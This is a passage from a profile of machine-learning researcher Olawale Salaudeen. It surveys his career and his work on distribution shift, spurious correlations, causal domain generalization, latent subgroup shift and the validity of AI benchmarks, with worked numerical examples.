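# Olawale Salaudeen: career and research, from distribution shift to the measurement of AI

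## Education, positions and the two questions behind the work

Olawale (Wale) Salaudeen is a machine-learning researcher who studies why AI systems fail outside the conditions they were trained and tested in. He holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Since then he has worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research.

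Salaudeen's work centers on two questions, which are when a model keeps working as the data change and what anyone can properly conclude from a test score. On his website, he divides his research into three themes: valid measurement of AI capabilities and risks, the separation of causal from spurious mechanisms in AI behavior, and methods for adapting a system while it is in use, without retraining it. The last two both deal with changing data, so they fall under the first question.

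### Cows, grass and test scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of cows and photographs of camels. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until it makes few errors on a collection of labeled photographs, the training data, so nobody has to write down what a cow looks like. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand, the background is a good clue to the animal, and can even be a better one than the animal's shape.

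An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that the background matches the animal (grass for a cow, sand for a camel) in 95% of the photographs, and that the animal's shape, as the classifier detects it, indicates the right animal in 90%. Suppose also that the two clues are wrong independently of each other. When they agree, the classifier can give the answer they share. When they conflict, as with a cow-like shape on sand, the background favors "camel" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the shape favors "cow" by 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Combining them gives odds of 19 to 9 for "camel". The classifier with the fewest errors therefore always follows the background alone. It is right on 95% of new photographs from the same source, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses only shape.

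On a coast where cows wander onto the beach and camels graze on grass, the background might match the animal in only 20% of the photographs. The background classifier's accuracy would then drop to 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The shape classifier's accuracy would stay at 90% if shapes are as easy to make out there.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of Salaudeen's early research. The 95% is the background classifier's *in-distribution accuracy*, its accuracy on new data like the training data. The 20% is its *out-of-distribution accuracy*, its accuracy on data that differ from the training data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, here the difference between the pasture and the beach. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link that helps prediction in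 the training data but does not hold elsewhere. The word "spurious" can mislead, since the link is real in the pasture photographs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), a talk Salaudeen gave at MIT, also emphasizes this instability, describing spurious correlations as "unstable statistical associations".

The cow example is unusually easy because everyone already knows that grass is not part of a cow. With a medical scan or a loan application, people may not know which patterns a model depends on or which of them will stop holding. In *Measurement and Intervention* (2026), a faculty candidate seminar at Illinois, Salaudeen starts from the premise that systems that do well in one environment often fail in another, and that "we rarely know in advance where, why, or by how much."

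The same example leads to the question about test scores. Suppose the developers set aside some of the pasture photographs and publish them as a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark more briefly as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The background classifier scores 95 on the developers' benchmark, and the shape classifier scores 90. The scores are correct, but the background classifier is not better at recognizing cows, and no number of extra pasture photographs would reveal this.

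Nobody can observe skill at recognizing animals directly, so people infer it from results. Such a trait is called a *construct*. *AI Construct Lexis*, a project by Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues to catalog the constructs that AI researchers use, gives reasoning and software engineering ability as examples of capabilities, and safety and bias as examples of risks. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broader one. The 95% score strongly supports "this model sorts photographs from these pastures" but barely supports "this model recognizes cows".

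In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues reduce the check to a few questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test cover, and do they match? *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on AI tools, uses two terms from the study of testing that describe kinds of mismatch. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test covers only part of the ability in question. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability. The pasture benchmark has both faults because it leaves out cows on beaches and rewards attention to grass.

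Real benchmarks can go wrong in much the same way. Desai and colleagues ranked 53 language models on each of 56 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. But the ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias, matched the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ may therefore measure reasoning, which would be a problem because it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. Agreement between rankings is not conclusive evidence of what a test measures, and part of the mismatch may arise because benchmarks define "bias" differently, a possibility that Desai and colleagues take seriously. Salaudeen is not an author of the paper, but his doctoral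 advisor is, and it cites his 2025 work among the efforts to bring this kind of check into AI.

### Texas A&M, Illinois and Stanford

Salaudeen is a native of Nigeria who grew up around Dallas. He earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Texas A&M University, with minors in computer science and mathematics. According to Faculty Advance, his undergraduate research was mostly on motion planning and controls for robots, which means choosing a robot's path and keeping the robot on it. He switched to computer science for graduate school and began doctoral research at Illinois under Sanmi Koyejo.

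Koyejo was already interested in measurement. In an April seminar talk, *The Measurement and Mismeasurement of Trustworthy ML*, Koyejo (2021) argued that reliably measuring the failures of machine learning is the first step toward building systems people can trust. One of his examples was that widely used fairness metrics often conflict with one another and can widen the gaps between groups. The talk's abstract is weak evidence of what he passed on to Salaudeen as his advisor, but it does show that Koyejo was considering the question about test scores at Illinois well before Salaudeen published on it.

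His own research began with the other question. He passed his qualifying exam in spring 2021. That fall, a workshop on distribution shifts at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted his paper on domain generalization. Domain generalization means training a model on data from several sources so that it works on data from a new source.

In fall 2022 Salaudeen moved to Stanford University as a visiting student to continue working with Koyejo, who is now an assistant professor there and keeps an adjunct post at Illinois. Koyejo leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab (STAIR), whose subject he describes as "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". Illinois granted Salaudeen's doctorate, although several biographies, including the one on his own site, name both Illinois and the Stanford lab as the places where he earned it. The 2026 seminar announcement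 at Illinois lists a PhD from Illinois and a visiting student appointment at Stanford, and STAIR also says he earned the degree at Illinois while "affiliated with" the lab.

He also did four internships. During his doctorate he worked with Eric Goodman at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. In summer 2022 he joined Google Brain, since absorbed into Google DeepMind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Alex D'Amour hosted him in a group that worked on causality. In 2023, after passing his preliminary exam, he joined the self-driving car company Cruise, on the team responsible for how its vehicles behave.

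Salaudeen's last internship is the one most clearly connected to his later work. In fall 2023 he became a research intern under Moritz Hardt in the Social Foundations of Computation department at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which now lists him among the department's alumni. By the following spring he had released *ImageNot*, the earliest benchmark study on his list of selected work. *ImageNot* tests whether model rankings on ImageNet, a famous collection of labeled pictures, carry over to a very different collection. He was therefore studying tests before he had finished his dissertation on models, so the two lines of work overlapped.

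He defended his dissertation in summer 2024. Its title, "Towards Externally Valid Machine Learning: A Spurious Correlations Perspective", combines the two vocabularies. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the data and setting that produced it. Experimental scientists ask whether a result from one group of volunteers applies to everyone else. For a classifier, the equivalent question is whether it can still recognize the cow on the beach. During these years he held a Sloan Scholarship, a Beckman Graduate Research Fellowship, a GEM Associate Fellowship and a National Science Foundation traineeship in Miniature Brain Machinery.

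### MIT, the Broad Institute and Schmidt Sciences

In fall 2024 Salaudeen joined MIT as a postdoctoral associate. His supervisor there was Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the Healthy ML Lab, which works on machine learning for health. Both of his questions have practical importance in medicine, where a model that works on one population of patients may be used on another. Salaudeen names changing populations as one of the conditions under which he wants AI systems to stay reliable. In spring 2025 he added a postdoctoral post at the Broad Institute's Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center.

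That summer he announced that he would spend the next year at Schmidt Sciences in New York as a Visiting AI Scientist and AI Center Fellow in Residence. The fellowship pays for *AI Construct Lexis*. Besides listing constructs, Salaudeen and colleagues want to connect each one to the instruments meant to measure it, such as benchmarks and user surveys, and to the behavior it should predict. They call this a *nomological network*, a term from psychology. In the cow example, such a network would link "recognizes cows" to both the pasture benchmark and performance on the beach, and would show that the two are not connected to each other. The project is still under development. Its team includes Koyejo, Ghassemi and two researchers from the Max Planck Institute, so most of the places where Salaudeen trained are represented on it.

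By the end of 2025, measurement took up a large part of his professional life. He was co-organizing a workshop in Copenhagen on the science of benchmarking and evaluating AI, and his paper *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on the evaluation of language models. He also continued to work on distribution shift. His study of failures that come from spurious correlations received a spotlight at the main NeurIPS conference that year, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. He also served as a program chair of the Machine Learning for Health conference in San Diego.

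Accounts of his current position differ. Salaudeen's website, whose latest news dates from fall 2025, lists the MIT, Broad and Schmidt Sciences posts as current. Schmidt Sciences, on an undated staff page, calls him a Visiting AI Scientist who was "previously" at MIT and the Broad. The Illinois announcement for his seminar of April 27, 2026 describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and the Broad Institute, and mentions the Schmidt Sciences fellowship only among his honors. He most likely kept the MIT and Broad posts during his year in New York, since the Illinois announcement is the latest dated account and agrees with his own.

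The seminar was part of Salaudeen's search for a tenure-track position, which can lead to a permanent professorship. He had said on his site that he was looking for one starting in fall 2026. He told Faculty Advance that he valued the freedom to pursue "fundamental and long-term research problems" and hoped to mentor others as his own advisors had mentored him. His last documented position is the postdoctoral one he held in April 2026, though he may have taken another since.

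## Doctoral research: models that do not depend on unstable correlations

During his doctorate, Salaudeen worked on two responses to distribution shift, domain generalization and domain adaptation. A *domain* is a source of data, such as a hospital, a season or the site of a wildlife camera. In domain generalization, developers train a model on several domains and cannot adjust it to the new domain where it will be used. Domain adaptation also uses unlabeled data from the new domain. For example, a hospital might have thousands of X-rays but no money to pay experts to label them, and developers can still use those X-rays to adjust a model trained elsewhere.

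A model that is not adjusted for a new domain has to ignore a spurious correlation, since the correlation may reverse there. But if developers can work out how the correlation has changed, the model can keep using it.

### Separating stable from unstable features

Most methods for domain generalization are meant to improve on *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary practice of training a model to minimize its average error on the training data. A classifier trained this way on the pasture photographs learns to rely on the grass. The best-known alternative when Salaudeen began was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best predictor in every training domain. But IRM can still rely on spurious correlations unless there are more training domains than unstable features.

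Salaudeen and Koyejo proposed an additional constraint in a 2021 workshop paper, *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization*. They named it Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI) and developed it in a 2022 preprint, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, and a 2024 conference paper, *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*.

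The constraint comes from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the preprint, the graph is a chain:

$$Z_c \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z_e$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome to predict, $Z_c$ its causes and $Z_e$ its effects. The domain may influence the causes and the effects, but not the outcome directly. Salaudeen and Koyejo give the example of the spread of a disease. Vaccination rates and public health policies are causes, and coughing is an effect, which also varies with the season. The causes affect the spread in the same way all year, but a cough is better evidence of the disease in some seasons than in others. A good predictor for every season would therefore use the causes and ignore the coughing.

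The difficulty is that the model receives only a mixture of the two, such as the pixels of an image, and nobody tells it which parts are which. TCRI trains it to split its internal representation of the input $X$ into a stable part $\Phi(X)$ and an unstable part $\Psi(X)$ that satisfy

$$\Phi(X) \perp \Psi(X) \mid Y, e$$

where $e$ is the domain. In words, among cases with the same outcome in the same domain, the stable part carries no information about the unstable part. The true causes and effects have this property, because in the graph the causes affect the coughing only by way of the disease.

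The property fails if the model puts one cause in each part. If the disease is spreading in a town with a high vaccination rate, the town's other policies are probably weak, since something must explain the outbreak. Two unrelated causes become informative about each other once the outcome is known, so the property holds only if the model keeps all the causes in the same part. Keeping them together matters because a predictor that uses only some of the causes can look stable in training and still fail later, when a cause it left out begins to vary.

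The 2024 version minimizes the sum of three terms, averaged over the training domains:

$$R^e(\theta_c \circ \Phi) \;+\; R^e(\theta_e \circ (\Phi \oplus \Psi)) \;+\; \beta \, L_{\mathrm{TCRI}}(\Phi, \Psi)$$

The first term is the error of a single predictor $\theta_c$, shared by all domains, that uses only the stable part. The second is the error of a separate predictor $\theta_e$ for each domain, which uses both parts. Including this error stops the model from discarding information to satisfy the condition. The third term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes statistical dependence between the parts, computed separately for each label. After training, developers keep only the stable part and the shared predictor. The preprint's objective has a fourth term, a version of the IRM penalty.

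In the preprint, Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that the stable part recovers exactly the causes if it passes IRM's test of invariance and the two parts together satisfy the condition and preserve all the information about the outcome. In the conference paper, they drop the invariance requirement and assume linear mechanisms, an input from which both kinds of feature can be recovered, and data whose statistical independences match the graph. Under those assumptions, they state, the condition is necessary and sufficient. But the condition treats the two parts alike, so it cannot by itself show which one is stable, and the proof does not cover a model that has learned them with their roles swapped.

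The conference paper covers two more graphs. In one, the outcome causes the stable features, as a disease causes its symptoms. In the other, the unstable features are redundant. For example, severe illness leads both to long hospital stays and to readmission, so the length of stay doesn't help predict readmission once the severity is known. ERM is good enough in that case, which Salaudeen and Koyejo call "easy".

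### Colored digits, paintings and camera traps

The main test was ColoredMNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads shapes perfectly scores 75%. Each image is colored, and the color matches the label for 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A model trained on the first two domains scores highest there by following color, and then fails in the third.

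Salaudeen and Koyejo added two image datasets. In Spurious PACS, the task is to classify a picture as urban, such as a house, or non-urban, such as a giraffe. In one domain the urban pictures are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings, in another this is reversed, and the third contains only photographs. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras at four sites, and Salaudeen and Koyejo classed it as an easy case. They held out each domain in turn as the unseen one. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-domain accuracy, in percent. GroupDRO is a method that trains for the worst-performing group.

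| Method | ColoredMNIST | Spurious PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 / 10.0 | 57.2 / 31.2 | 44.2 / 35.1 |
| IRM | 51.7 / 9.9 | 54.7 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 32.6 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 / 9.9 | 58.5 / 37.7 | 47.8 / 39.9 |
| TCRI | 59.6 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 62.3 | 49.2 / 40.4 |

TCRI came first on every measure, against eight baselines in all. Removing the second term of its objective lowered its worst-domain accuracy on ColoredMNIST from 45.1% to 27.7%.

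These wins are less impressive than they look. On ColoredMNIST, TCRI's worst-domain accuracy of 45.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing. (The preprint's version reached 53.0% in the worst domain, but with a lower average of 55.9%.) On Spurious PACS, TCRI scored 65.0% on the photographs, where ERM scored 97.6%. Four of the seven kinds of picture count as urban, so a model that always answered "urban" might do nearly as well as TCRI, and the paper does not compare the two. TCRI did perform much more evenly across domains, but it lost accuracy in doing so.

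Part of TCRI's advantage also came from how the researchers picked the final model. Each method yields one candidate for each choice of settings. For the baselines, they chose the candidate with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, which favors models that rely on color. For TCRI on the hard datasets, they chose the candidate that best satisfied the independence condition. When they instead used labeled data from the unseen domain to choose the model for every method, IRM reached about 62% in the worst ColoredMNIST domain and TCRI reached 65.7%. Developers don't have such data in practice, and Salaudeen and Koyejo call model selection under distribution shift an important open problem.

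The main objection to TCRI is that its causal assumptions are hard to check. Users must judge whether a dataset follows one of the permitted graphs, usually without seeing the features the graph describes. If a hospital diagnosed identical patients differently from its neighbors, the hospital would directly influence the outcome. This would violate TCRI's assumptions, and its guarantee would no longer hold.

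Salaudeen and Koyejo point out in the preprint that the separate predictors can be used to check whether the method has confused stable and unstable parts. If a predictor trained for one domain works equally well in another, the supposedly unstable part may be stable after all. They leave the fix to future work. They also concede that TCRI is very conservative and gives up useful information when the new domain resembles the old ones. They recommend it where the new domain may differ a lot and a failure would be serious, and say ERM may be enough elsewhere.

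### Adjusting to a hidden change in the population

Salaudeen worked on adaptation in a larger collaboration with Alexander D'Amour, Stephen Pfohl and others at Google, and Arthur Gretton and Matt Kusner of University College London. They studied what happens when two populations contain the same groups in different proportions and nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) named this *latent subgroup shift* in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*.

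Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a hospital's patients have higher incomes and 20% have lower incomes. Fever affects 20% of the higher-income patients and 40% of the lower-income patients. Of those with a fever, 10% of the higher-income patients and 70% of the lower-income patients have a certain infection. Out of 1,000 patients, 240 have a fever (160 higher-income and 80 lower-income), and 72 of these have the infection (16 and 56). A model trained there will correctly learn that a patient with a fever has a 30% risk of infection.

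At a second hospital, half the patients have lower incomes. Of 1,000 patients there, 300 have a fever (100 in one income group and 200 in the other), and 150 of these have the infection (10 and 140), so the correct risk for a patient with a fever is 50%. Nothing has changed within either group, but the link between fever and infection is different in the population as a whole. This breaks the standard assumption of *covariate shift*, that the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way everywhere. A hidden group can also break the other standard assumption, *label shift*, that patients with the same diagnosis look alike everywhere.

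If the first hospital had recorded incomes, the repair would be simple. With $p$ for the first hospital, $q$ for the second and $U$ for the group, the corrected prediction is

$$q(Y \mid X) \;\propto\; \sum_i p(Y \mid X, U=i)\; p(U=i \mid X)\; \frac{q(U=i)}{p(U=i)}$$

Each group's risk stays the same, and only its weight changes. The second hospital can find the new weights without any diagnoses. Its overall fever rate is 30%, and the two groups have fever rates of 20% and 40%, so each group must make up half of its patients.

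Since neither hospital recorded incomes, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two more variables. A *proxy*, $W$, is a noisy indicator of the hidden group, such as the region where a patient lives. Within a group, it must be unrelated to everything else. A *concept*, $C$, is a higher-level description that carries all the influence of the raw inputs on the outcome within each group. Their example is a physician's summary of the presence and spread of an infection, which links measurements such as temperature to the diagnosis.

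These variables reveal the groups because region and temperature are unrelated within each group, so any link between them in the pooled records must come from the mixture of groups. The method tabulates region against temperature for all patients whose physician's summary is the same, then makes a second table that counts only those with the disease. Each group contributes the same pattern to both tables, but in the second the pattern is scaled down by the group's disease rate. If the rates differ, matrix algebra (an eigendecomposition) can separate the patterns. This recovers the groups without their names, which is enough because the formula sums over all the groups.

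The proof also requires that every group at the new hospital appear at the old one, and that the inputs and the proxy vary enough to tell the groups apart. In a simulation where one group grew from 10% to 90% of the population, an unadjusted model's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural-network version of the adjustment reached 0.81, and a model trained on labeled data from the new population reached 0.92. Correcting for covariate shift instead gave 0.33, much worse than no adjustment.

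Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, found a way to skip the recovery of the groups. They estimate a *bridge function* $h(w,c)$, which gives a number to each combination of proxy and concept. They choose it so that its average over the proxy values of similar patients equals the expected outcome:

$$E_p[Y \mid c, x] = \sum_w h(w,c)\, p(w \mid c, x)$$

The same function is valid at the new hospital, because the proxy and the outcome relate to the hidden group in the same way there. Averaging it over the new hospital's proxies and concepts gives the corrected prediction. The hidden variable no longer has to consist of a few distinct groups, but the new hospital has to record more information. A variant does not need concepts if there are at least as many source hospitals with labeled data as hidden groups.

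| Method | Labeled source data | Unlabeled data from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the groups | inputs, concepts, proxies, outcomes | inputs |
| Bridge function with concepts | inputs, concepts, proxies, outcomes | inputs, concepts, proxies |
| Bridge function with several sources | inputs, proxies, outcomes | inputs, proxies |

Tsai and colleagues also ran a small test on real chest X-rays, which they resampled to change the relationship between a clear scan and the patient's sex. The radiologist's report served as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. The version of their method that used concepts recovered much of the accuracy lost to the shift. The version that used multiple source domains did no better than comparable methods that ignored the new domain. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two source domains may have been too few, or too similar.

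The main objection to these methods is that suitable proxies may not exist. Age is a plausible sign of many things about a patient, but it probably also affects the X-ray directly, which the theory forbids. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and proxies may be unavailable or unsuitable, and that the assumptions are typically untestable because nobody observes the group. They reply that the theory shows which data are worth collecting, so hospitals could record concepts and proxies by design. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) relaxes one requirement by allowing proxies too coarse to distinguish every hidden group. It combines the groups that look identical through the proxy and shows that the right predictor is still recoverable if the domains differ from one another in enough ways.

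### Subgroup fairness and the dissertation

Salaudeen also worked with Pfohl, D'Amour and other Google collaborators to apply causal graphs to differences between groups of people within one dataset, first in workshop papers and then in a study of fairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that equal accuracy across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, because even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on groups whose health differs. They argue that if the data also misrepresent the population, comparing the groups' scores can mislead unless analysts make explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

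In his dissertation, *Towards externally valid machine learning* (2024), Salaudeen argues for using causality to build models free of spurious correlations. He also sets out conditions under which a robustness test measures what it is supposed to, so that success on a benchmark carries over to real use. He and Koyejo had already encountered this problem in the TCRI experiments. On the standard datasets, ERM did about as well as the methods meant to replace it, so they chose datasets designed so that ERM fails.

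## Testing the benchmarks: what rankings and averages can hide

Before Salaudeen and Koyejo, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also found that ordinary training (ERM) did well. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a shared test bed of seven datasets, because published comparisons of domain generalization methods used different data, networks and ways of choosing a final model. When they ran the methods under the same conditions, carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on every dataset. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing.

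Either the specialized methods did not work, or the datasets did not contain the problem the methods were designed to solve. For example, if nearly every cow in the test photographs still stands on grass, a model that ignores grass has no advantage over one that relies on it.

An appendix to the 2022 TCRI preprint contains early evidence that the choice of datasets matters. Salaudeen and Koyejo suspected, from earlier theory, that ERM does well when the new domain is roughly a blend of the training domains. ColoredMNIST does not meet this condition because the link between color and label reverses in its third domain. They added a fourth domain and again held out each domain in turn. When color matched the label in 70% of the added images, ERM scored 73–75% on the three domains where color usually matched the label and 16% on the reversed one. When color matched in only 20% of the added images,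 the training data always included a domain where color usually did not match the label, and ERM scored between 53% and 67% on all four domains. The gap between ERM's median and worst accuracy fell from about 57 points to 9.

TCRI's advantage disappeared too. With the 70% domain, its better version had a worst-domain accuracy of 53.6%, against 43.8% for IRM, the best baseline. With the 20% domain, that version reached 62.2%, and GroupDRO reached 69.7%. The methods were the same in both experiments, so the choice of domains determined whether TCRI outperformed the baselines.

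### ImageNot and the ranking of architectures

At the Max Planck Institute, Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt studied the external validity of benchmarks, meaning whether findings on one dataset hold on others. During the 2010s, researchers designed many neural-network architectures with ImageNet in mind, so some of their progress might have been limited to ImageNet. A model that is 85% accurate on ImageNet might be more or less accurate on other data, even if architectures keep the same ranking.

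*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had already provided some evidence of such a split. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on a new test set that imitated the original, but the order of the models barely changed. However, the new pictures came from the same website and belonged to the same classes, and the models had all been trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore built a dataset for *ImageNot* (2024) that matched ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but differed from it in as many other ways as they could manage.

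ImageNot draws its images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. Its classes are nouns that appear in the captions and in WordNet, a database of English words, excluding any that overlapped with ImageNet's classes or had too few images. For each noun, the dataset keeps the images whose captions best matched the noun's dictionary definition, as measured by RoBERTa, a language model not trained on ImageNet. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so many are wrong. ImageNot's classes are mostly unrelated things, such as cleats and batter, whereas ImageNet has 147 categories of dog. A classifier trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

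Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet, EfficientNet, Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. They knew what ranking to expect and could have kept adjusting a model until its rank matched. To prevent this, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and the same short list of settings to tune, and allowed a wider search only if a model failed to train.

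The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet was the least accurate on both, with 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, and EfficientNet was the most accurate, with 85% and about 60%. On each dataset, the best model was about one and a half times as accurate as the worst. Across all nine, improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

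Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark's main purpose should be to rank models reliably, and that this may not require clean labels. Their evidence is strong for the comparison they made, though it covers only nine architectures, each chosen because it was influential and marked a notable shift in design. It is weaker for ranking two models that are half a point apart. When they trained the architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best models overlapped in some of the experiments. ImageNet also remained the better dataset for pretraining, or training a model on one task before adapting it to another.

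A stable ranking doesn't make the score itself meaningful. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts ImageNot as evidence that rankings are stable, but criticizes how the ImageNet competition scored answers. A model got five guesses per picture. For a dog on a street, it could guess three dog breeds, "mailbox" and "street sign", all plausible, and still be marked wrong.

### Evaluating methods and evaluating models

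ImageNot compared methods for building models. It trained each architecture on the new data before testing it, so it does not show how a model already trained on ImageNet would do on unfamiliar pictures. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, argue that researchers often confuse these two uses of a dataset. One is evaluating methods, which means comparing algorithms under controlled conditions, where only the ranking matters. The other is evaluating a model, which means judging what one fixed system can do and requires a score that is valid in absolute terms.

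Suppose, with invented numbers, that models built with method A answer 70% of new questions correctly and models built with method B answer 60%. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, the scores drop to about 56% and 48%, but A still leads. A distortion that affects all models alike does little harm to a comparison of methods. Now suppose the key is correct, but B's developers trained their model on half of the test questions, and it gets all of those right. It scores 80% (100% on that half and 60% on the other) and overtakes A. Anyone relying on the leaderboard will pick the worse method and overrate B's model by 20 points.

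Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase use simple formulations and synthetic experiments to show that both errors can happen. The Stanford AIMS Lab blog post *compass and certificate* similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to identify the better system, and as a certificate, to establish how good a system is. It adds that developers need evidence for both uses, but of different kinds.

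### Tests on which the shortcut still wins

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou, Shiny Weng and Koyejo returned to the question of why ERM performs so well. They argue that many popular benchmarks are misspecified because the data change between training and test in ways that don't make spurious correlations harmful. These benchmarks therefore cannot show the benefit of removing such correlations.

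Suppose the background correctly identifies the animal in 90% of training images, while the animal's shape does so in 80% of both training and test images. If the background is right for 85% of test images, it has become less reliable, but a model that relies on it still beats one that relies on shape, by 85% to 80%. A researcher who successfully removed this shortcut would therefore see accuracy fall. If the background is right for only 10% of test images, the shortcut model loses by 10% to 80%. The shape model is more accurate only when the background is right for less than 80% of test images.

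The same numbers explain why *accuracy on the line* is a warning sign. This is the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, close to a straight line. Imagine a set of models that each follow the cue for a share $w$ of the images, picked at random, and the shape for the rest. If the cue is right for $c$ percent of the test images, the accuracies in percent are

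$$\text{in-distribution} = 80 + 10w, \qquad \text{out-of-distribution} = 80 + (c-80)\,w$$

Relying more on the cue always raises in-distribution accuracy. When $c = 85$, it also raises out-of-distribution accuracy, so the models form a rising line. When $c = 10$, the line falls steeply. A strong rising line therefore suggests that relying on the cue did no harm in the test.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo had stated the condition in general terms. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies. The lack of a strong positive correlation does not establish that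 a benchmark meets the condition, since a useless test with random labels would lack one too.

ColoredMNIST meets the condition when its reversed domain is used for testing, but according to the 2025 paper, most leading benchmarks do not. In Salaudeen's later measurements, the usual versions of PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (photographs from four older collections) and Terra Incognita all show strong positive correlations, between 0.81 and 0.95.

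The pattern also depends on which models are compared. In the simple example, the models differ only in their use of the cue, but real models also differ in how well they recognize shapes, and better shape recognition raises both accuracies. If the models differ mostly in that skill, their results could form a rising line even on a test where using the cue lowers accuracy. Teney and colleagues found in 2023 that a more diverse pool of models revealed other patterns on some real datasets.

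Critics can also reply that natural shifts may rarely reverse a correlation. If the cue stays at 85% wherever people will use the model, the shortcut model is the better one, and a benchmark built around a reversal would steer developers away from it. Salaudeen answers that some uses cannot tolerate even a rare reversal. He told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that "we see some critical situations where models need to be more robust". This justifies using reversal benchmarks as stress tests, but it doesn't show how common reversals are.

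### Failures inside a good average

A reversal can also affect only part of a test set and be hidden by the average. Suppose a test has 700 ordinary images and 300 misleading ones. A new model raises accuracy on the ordinary images from 70% to 90% but lowers it on the misleading ones from 60% to 30%. The number of correct answers goes from 490 + 180 = 670 to 630 + 90 = 720, so total accuracy rises from 67% to 72%, even though the new model gets most of the misleading images wrong.

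Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in benchmarks that show accuracy on the line. Most benchmarks do not record what might make an image misleading, so their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for the groups using only the models' answers:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
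2. Record whether each model gets each out-of-distribution example right.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and look for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.
5. Repeat with other sizes to find the largest subset that still has a clearly negative correlation, which they define as −0.3 or lower.

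There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in step 3. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert s \rVert_1\big)^2$$

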